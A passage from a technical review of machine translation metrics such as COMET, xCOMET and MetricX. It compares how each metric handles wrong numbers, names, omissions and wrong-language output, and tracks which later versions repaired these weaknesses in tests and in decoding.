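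Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, trained with the same xCOMET reward, didn't collapse, and its average rating rose from 66.0 to 77.8. A successful training run is weak evidence that a metric is sound, because training another model on the same metric may expose a weakness that the first run didn't.

### Selection and training as tests of a metric

| Failure | Evidence from selection | Evidence from training |
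|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers and names | COMET | not measured |
| Wrong language | MetricX-24, CometKiwi | COMET-QE, MetricX-24 |
| Copied source | no confirmed case | xCOMET, MetricX-24 |
| Universal translation | no reported case | BLEURT, BARTScore |
| Translation repeated as its own reference | no reported case | MetricX-24 |

Training and selection can both expose this error when the translation model already makes it. Before it was trained against the metric, LLaMAX wrote 7.67% of its translations in the wrong language. If these errors were spread evenly, 47% of pools with eight candidates would contain at least one, so a decoder would have had many chances to choose it. The errors probably cluster in a few languages, where a decoder would find them harder to avoid, and are rarer in the rest.

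Finding universal translations required training or a direct search because an ordinary model would almost never translate an unrelated sentence as that exact hotel review. If the review entered the candidate pool, MBR decoding would offer little protection. The review scores well against almost any text, so the other samples would not lower its average much.

Passing an MBR test shows only that a metric avoids choosing bad translations from the candidates that one model tends to produce. This is useful evidence for reranking similar candidates, but weak evidence that the metric is safe as a reward. Training on the metric also changes the candidates, so a developer who plans to combine this training with MBR decoding would need to repeat the test with the trained model.

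A training test can't replace the MBR test either. COMET didn't collapse in the 2023 training experiments, yet Amrhein and Sennrich had already shown that MBR decoding with other early versions of it selects translations with wrong numbers. Yan and colleagues identified failures by sharp drops in the other metrics, which they acknowledge can't reveal a defect that all the metrics share. This method would also miss a model that gets more digits wrong while its wording improves, because a wrong digit barely changes a COMET score.

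## Which metric versions repaired which weaknesses

Amrhein and Sennrich tried to make COMET penalize wrong digits more heavily by retraining it on corrupted translations. Later developers added other kinds of examples, error labels and inputs. These attempts can be compared by what changed in training, which errors the new version was tested on, and whether anyone decoded with it afterwards.

### Retraining COMET on damaged translations

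COMET's original training data held about 640,000 rated translations from 2017 to 2019. Amrhein and Sennrich took the German–English and English–German ones that contained a number or a name and made one random edit to each, either adding, deleting or substituting a character or replacing an entire number. This gave them about 61,000 damaged examples. They set each example's training target to the human score of the intact translation minus a fixed penalty, measured in standard deviations of the raters' scores. They trained three models, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and repeated the sensitivity analysis. The table shows the average change in score after an edit.

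| Model | Numbers | Names | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DA model | −0.037 | −0.068 | −0.232 |
| Penalty of 0.2 | −0.047 | −0.069 | −0.219 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | −0.219 | −0.198 | −0.279 |
| Penalty of 0.8 | −0.393 | −0.343 | −0.337 |

With the largest penalty, editing a number lowered the score ten times as much as before, and slightly more than editing a noun. But substituting a single digit still lowered it less than one wrong letter in a noun did. The drops were 0.305 for the digit and 0.394 for the letter from German to English, and 0.264 and 0.351 from English to German.

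The training examples included misspelt names but never a different name, so whole-name replacement tests whether the retrained model generalized to an error it had not seen. It did so only in part. The average penalty for a misspelling rose from 0.05 to 0.37, while the penalty for a different name rose from 0.11 to 0.27, so the retrained model penalized a different name less than a misspelt one.

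Agreement with human ratings of whole systems hardly changed. Over 18 language pairs, the average correlation rose by 0.006 with the 0.8 penalty. Individual pairs changed more (English–Russian fell from 0.925 to 0.863 with the 0.2 penalty), so the average gain is probably noise. If sensitivity to numbers can grow tenfold while the correlation barely changes, a higher correlation in a newer metric is no evidence that it handles numbers better.

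Adding more damaged examples didn't help. Amrhein and Sennrich tried shares from 10% to 100% of the training data, and the gap between numbers or names and nouns was smallest at 10%. Correlation with human ratings also declined slowly once the share passed 25%.

Retraining had the worrying side effect of reducing the penalty for an untranslated copy of the source, from 0.593 to 0.306 for German to English and from 1.449 to 0.852 for English to German. Leaving a whole sentence in German then lowered the score about as much as one wrong digit. A copy keeps every number and name intact, and the new examples may have taught the model to give that too much weight. Amrhein and Sennrich don't discuss the change. The drop may also be partly due to chance, since the model with the 0.2 penalty lowered the scores of copies more than the original did.

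They then repeated the decoding experiment with the 0.8 model. The table shows F1 scores for numbers and names, as before.

| Utility metric | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DA model | 90.34 | 89.14 | 65.33 | 54.17 |
| Retrained model | 92.65 | 90.17 | 66.48 | 60.48 |
| chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 67.59 | 62.44 |
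| BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 65.14 | 62.50 |

Amrhein and Sennrich's conclusion that the retrained model still can't beat the lexical metrics holds from English to German, but from German to English the model scored above chrF++ on numbers and above BLEU on names. Its largest gain was on English–German names, where it closed about three quarters of the gap to BLEU.

The gains on numbers look small next to a tenfold increase in the penalty. One reason is that the script flags some correct numbers as errors, so even the second human translation scored only 94.83 and 95.66. Retraining closed half the gap to those scores for German to English but only a sixth for English to German. The retrained model also penalized damaged nouns almost 50% more than before. If it became more sensitive to other differences between candidates too, those could still outweigh a wrong number. Nobody checked the flagged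 numbers by hand this time, so a change of one point is weak evidence.

### Planted errors as training data

*Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation* (Alves, Rei and colleagues, 2022) introduced SMAUG, a program that adds more natural errors to sentences than random digits and letters. To create a wrong name, SMAUG hides a name in a sentence and has the language model mT5 fill the gap, so that "John saw a movie with Bob" becomes "Mike saw a movie with Bob". It changes numbers in the same way. To reverse a statement, it hides a verb, has a second model rewrite the sentence with a negation, and uses a third to confirm that the result contradicts the original. It can also insert content or delete the text between two punctuation marks.

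Alves and colleagues used SMAUG to build a hand-checked test set of 632 items. Each pairs a good machine translation with a copy of the reference that contains one planted error. The good translation is always worded differently from the reference, so a metric that rewards shared wording tends to score the bad one higher. Older learned metrics, including BLEURT-20 and the 2020 version of COMET, did better than chance on reversed, added and missing content but not on names and numbers. The metrics entered in the 2022 competition did much better, though wrong numbers remained the hardest category for those that use a reference.

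Alves and colleagues also measured the gap between the two scores when a metric ordered a pair correctly. Metrics that ordered more pairs correctly also had wider gaps, with a correlation of 0.89. This makes the SMAUG results more relevant to decoding than the WMT test on swapped numbers, which a metric could pass by penalizing the error only slightly.

They didn't train a metric on SMAUG's errors. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, did, using wrong names and numbers for 40% of COMET's training data. They compared this with three ways of giving COMET information about word overlap:

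- averaging its score with BLEU and chrF
- feeding the BLEU and chrF scores into the network
- aligning the translation with the reference and tagging each token "OK" if it matches and "BAD" if it doesn't

The table shows the percentage of DEMETR pairs that each version ordered correctly, and its rank correlation with MQM ratings.

| Version | All DEMETR errors | Critical errors | Correlation with MQM |
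|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 93.7 | 95.8 | 0.321 |
| With SMAUG examples | 93.7 | 95.5 | 0.322 |
| Averaged with BLEU and chrF | 95.1 | 96.9 | 0.317 |
| With BLEU and chrF as inputs | 95.6 | 97.0 | 0.323 |
| With word tags | 96.2 | 96.5 | 0.334 |

The SMAUG examples made no difference on DEMETR. DEMETR covers many kinds of edit, so an improvement limited to names and numbers could disappear in the average. It also records only which translation scores higher, so COMET's penalties could have grown without changing the ranking. The result is therefore compatible with the larger penalties that Amrhein and Sennrich measured.

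Word tags helped more, probably because they mark mismatches that COMET's averaged sentence vectors blur. A year that differs from the reference gets a "BAD" tag even if its vector is nearly the same. A correct synonym gets one too, so the network still has to learn which mismatches matter. Glushkova and colleagues didn't use any of these versions for decoding. In decoding with pseudo-references, a correct year would sometimes get a "BAD" tag because the sample it was compared with had the wrong year.

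### Error labels in COMET-22 and xCOMET

Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022), in *COMET-22*, trained part of the metric to find errors. COMET-22 is a weighted average of five scores. One comes from a COMET model trained on DA, and four come from a second model trained first on DA and then on MQM. The second model rates the translation with the source, with the reference and with both, and labels each token as good or bad. Its fourth score is the share of good tokens. This score alone gives wrong numbers no extra weight, since any bad token in a twenty-token translation lowers it by 5%.

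On the SMAUG errors, COMET-22 and its QE relative CometKiwi correctly ranked every pair in which the error reversed a statement. They also correctly ranked more than 86% of pairs with a wrong name and more than 65% of pairs with a wrong number, where guessing would give 50%. Rei and colleagues reported an overall accuracy gain of about 30% over two of the best metrics from the previous year. CometKiwi did better than COMET-22, which suggests that access to the reference made COMET-22 more sensitive to wording the translation shared with it.

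The component trained only on DA did worst. The *xCOMET* paper uses a checkpoint named wmt22-comet-da as its COMET-22 baseline, and judging by its name, that checkpoint probably contains only the DA component. If so, researchers who run it as COMET-22 don't get the part of the metric that handled critical errors best.

xCOMET goes further by grading the errors it finds as minor, major or critical. It turns them into a score like this:

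MQM-style score = (25 − minor − 5 × major − 10 × critical) / 25

xCOMET calculates one part of its final score from the number of errors it marks at each severity. This part can't fall below zero, and it makes up two ninths of the final score. One critical error lowers it by 0.4, which lowers the final score by about 9 points out of 100. A wrong number that xCOMET marks as critical therefore lowers the final score even if the rest of the network barely responds to it.

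xCOMET's training data included DEMETR and artificial hallucinations. Some hallucinations replaced the translation with a random sentence or an unrelated sentence of similar meaning, and others repeated a phrase up to ten times. To test xCOMET, the developers used SMAUG to damage English translations in which the metric had found no errors. The table gives the percentage of damaged translations in which xCOMET still found no errors.

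| Planted error | Chinese–English, XL | Chinese–English, XXL | Hebrew–English, XL | Hebrew–English, XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Wrong name | 3.7 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Reversed statement | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Added text | 3.7 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Words replaced by a language model | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

This is the best evidence that a learned metric can detect wrong numbers reliably. The evidence covers only translation into English, and the developers didn't run an older metric on the same sentences, so the size of the improvement over COMET-22 is unknown. The larger model wasn't consistently better. In translations from Chinese, it missed three times as many additions as the smaller one.

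The figures for added text conflict with those from ACES, where xCOMET-XXL scored the translation without the invented phrase higher in only 44% of pairs. The two tests define success differently. In the SMAUG test, the metric succeeds if it marks any error in the damaged text, while in ACES it must score the damaged translation below another machine translation, which may have errors of its own. SMAUG also inserts text that mT5 made up, while the extra phrase in ACES comes from translating a fuller version of the source, so it probably fits the sentence better. The comparison in ACES is closer to the one made during decoding.

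The developers tested detection of whole-sentence hallucinations on a German–English benchmark of more than 3,400 translations. They measured the chance that a metric scores a random hallucination below a random translation from the rest of the set, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Metric | All hallucinations | Unrelated to the source | Repeated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.829 | 0.878 | 0.883 |
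| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.839 | 0.834 | 0.902 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.865 | 0.907 | 0.922 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.890 | 0.964 | 0.844 |

xCOMET-XXL was much better at spotting translations unrelated to the source, but worse than COMET-22 at spotting repeated phrases, even though its training data included artificial examples of such repetition. Both xCOMET models did slightly better overall without the reference. The developers think that a hallucination can gain points by sharing a few words with it.

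### Synthetic failures in MetricX

MetricX-23 was trained on two kinds of artificial example, empty translations and copies of the reference. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) built a wider set by altering 500 translations for each of 49 language pairs. They gave gibberish and fluent but unrelated sentences the worst score of 25, scored shortened translations between 5 and 25, and penalized a missing final punctuation mark by 1 point. A small number of these examples was enough, with each kind appearing once for every 5,000 ordinary examples in the second stage of training.

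The test set pairs damaged translations with intact ones, using newer texts but the same recipes. The table shows the percentage of pairs that MetricX-23 and the main 2024 model each ordered correctly.

| Failure | 2023, with reference | 2024, with reference | 2023, without | 2024, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 100.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Fluent but unrelated | 88.1 | 98.7 | 96.4 | 99.4 |
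| Shortened translation | 57.8 | 96.3 | 63.3 | 97.3 |
| Translation given twice | 38.1 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.1 |
| Missing final punctuation | 66.0 | 82.4 | 69.9 | 69.3 |

The clearest repair is for shortened translations, which MetricX-23 barely distinguished from complete ones. Much of the improvement came from adding artificial examples to the training data. Without these examples, and without direct assessment (DA) ratings in the second stage of training, the version of MetricX-24 that uses a reference translation correctly distinguished shortened translations from complete ones 68.8% of the time. Adding the ratings raised this to 82.3%, and then adding the artificial examples raised it to 96.3%.

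But these omissions are large. Juraska and colleagues removed a whole sentence from longer passages and 20% to 80% of the words from the end of single sentences. A metric can learn to penalize a text that stops early without learning to penalize a missing "only" in the middle. Because the training and test examples were made the same way, the test can't show how well the metric detects other kinds of omissions.

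The developers left repeated translations out of the training data because the model with a reference, trained on the DA ratings alone, already got 99.6% of these pairs right. But when Liu and colleagues later trained a small model against MetricX-24 without a reference, the small model learned to write every translation twice. An accuracy of 98% still leaves some duplicates that score at least as well as the original, and training can exploit them.

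The artificial punctuation errors didn't help. Juraska and colleagues suspect that the examples were misleading because they were made from human references that were assumed to be perfect. If a reference already had errors, the version without its full stop would still have a target score of 1 when it deserved a worse one. The same problem could affect any attempt to teach a metric about small errors by adding them to translations that already contain others.

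None of the artificial failures in MetricX-24's training data involved a wrong number, a wrong name, a reversed statement or the wrong language. Even the unrelated sentences were in the requested language. The training therefore did not address the failure seen in the 2026 selection, where MetricX-24 scored Russian output above Kazakh.

### Language labels and other changes since 2025

In MetricX-25, Juraska and colleagues replaced mT5 with Gemma 3, a newer language model, and kept the artificial examples. They also added the names of the source and target languages to the input, plus the country for languages with several major dialects, so that the metric could recognize when leaving text untranslated is correct, such as between dialects. The language names could in principle also help the metric detect a translation in the wrong language, but the training data still had no examples made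 for that purpose. In MSLC25, the metric still usually scored English text above partly Chinese text when Chinese was the requested language.

The new version agreed with raters more often than MetricX-24 did about which of two translations was better. With a reference, agreement rose from 53.2% to 55.5% for English–German and from 53.9% to 57.7% for Japanese–Chinese. Agreement on system rankings fell for two of the three language pairs with MQM ratings. Juraska and colleagues report no results by type of failure, so it's unclear whether the gains on shortened and repeated translations remained after the language model changed.

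Removing the upper limit on scores may have created an inconsistency. The artificial examples still have 25 as their worst score, but a long, faithful translation with six major errors now scores 30. For long texts, the metric could therefore learn to rate an unrelated passage better than a flawed translation. Juraska and colleagues note the mismatch but consider it reasonable because most of the artificial examples are single sentences.

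GemSpanEval, developed alongside MetricX-25, marks the source content that a translation omits. The 2025 task didn't score those marks, so there is no measure of how well this works.

Other repairs each target one weakness. Training MetricX on errors per unit of length partly reduced its bias against longer passages. Kanojia and colleagues' language penalty stopped decoding from selecting translations in the wrong language, without changing the metrics.

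### What has been repaired

Among the developers of these versions, only Amrhein and Sennrich decoded with their new metric, a retrained COMET, and counted wrong numbers and names again. The papers on COMET-22, xCOMET, MetricX-24 and MetricX-25 instead report correlations and results on planted errors and hallucination benchmarks. Kovacs and colleagues decoded with xCOMET-XXL and an earlier version of MetricX, and accuracy generally fell, but their published averages don't separate errors in numbers and names from other accuracy errors.

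One obstacle to decoding with xCOMET and MetricX is the computation required. The original COMET compares stored sentence vectors, which takes little computation, but xCOMET and MetricX read the translation and reference together. With 100 samples, each sentence therefore requires 10,000 passes through MetricX's far larger network, or about 20,000 through xCOMET, which scores each pair both with and without the source. This is still feasible, since Kovacs and colleagues decoded with both metrics.

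In the table, "repaired" means that a metric handled nearly all errors of that kind in the named test. The last column shows whether anyone repeated the decoding test for that weakness with that metric version.

| Weakness | Version | Evidence | Verdict | Decoding repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | Retrained COMET | edits and decoding | reduced | yes |
| Wrong numbers | COMET-22 | planted errors | reduced | no |
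| Wrong numbers | xCOMET | planted errors, into English | repaired in this test | no |
| Wrong names | Retrained COMET | edits and decoding | reduced | yes |
| Wrong names | xCOMET | planted errors, into English | reduced | no |
| Reversed statements | COMET-22 | planted errors | repaired in this test | no |
| Large omissions | MetricX-24 | shortened translations | repaired in this test | no |
| Small omissions | MetricX-24, MetricX-25 | none from the developers | untested | no |
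| Invented phrases | xCOMET | SMAUG and ACES | conflicting results | no |
| Unrelated translations | MetricX-24 | planted errors | repaired in this test | no |
| Repeated translations | MetricX-24 | planted errors, training | reduced | no |
| Wrong language | MetricX-25 | mixed-language texts | unchanged | no |
| Copied source | Retrained COMET | control in the edit test | worse | no |
| Bias against long passages | MetricX trained on error density | joined passages | reduced | no |
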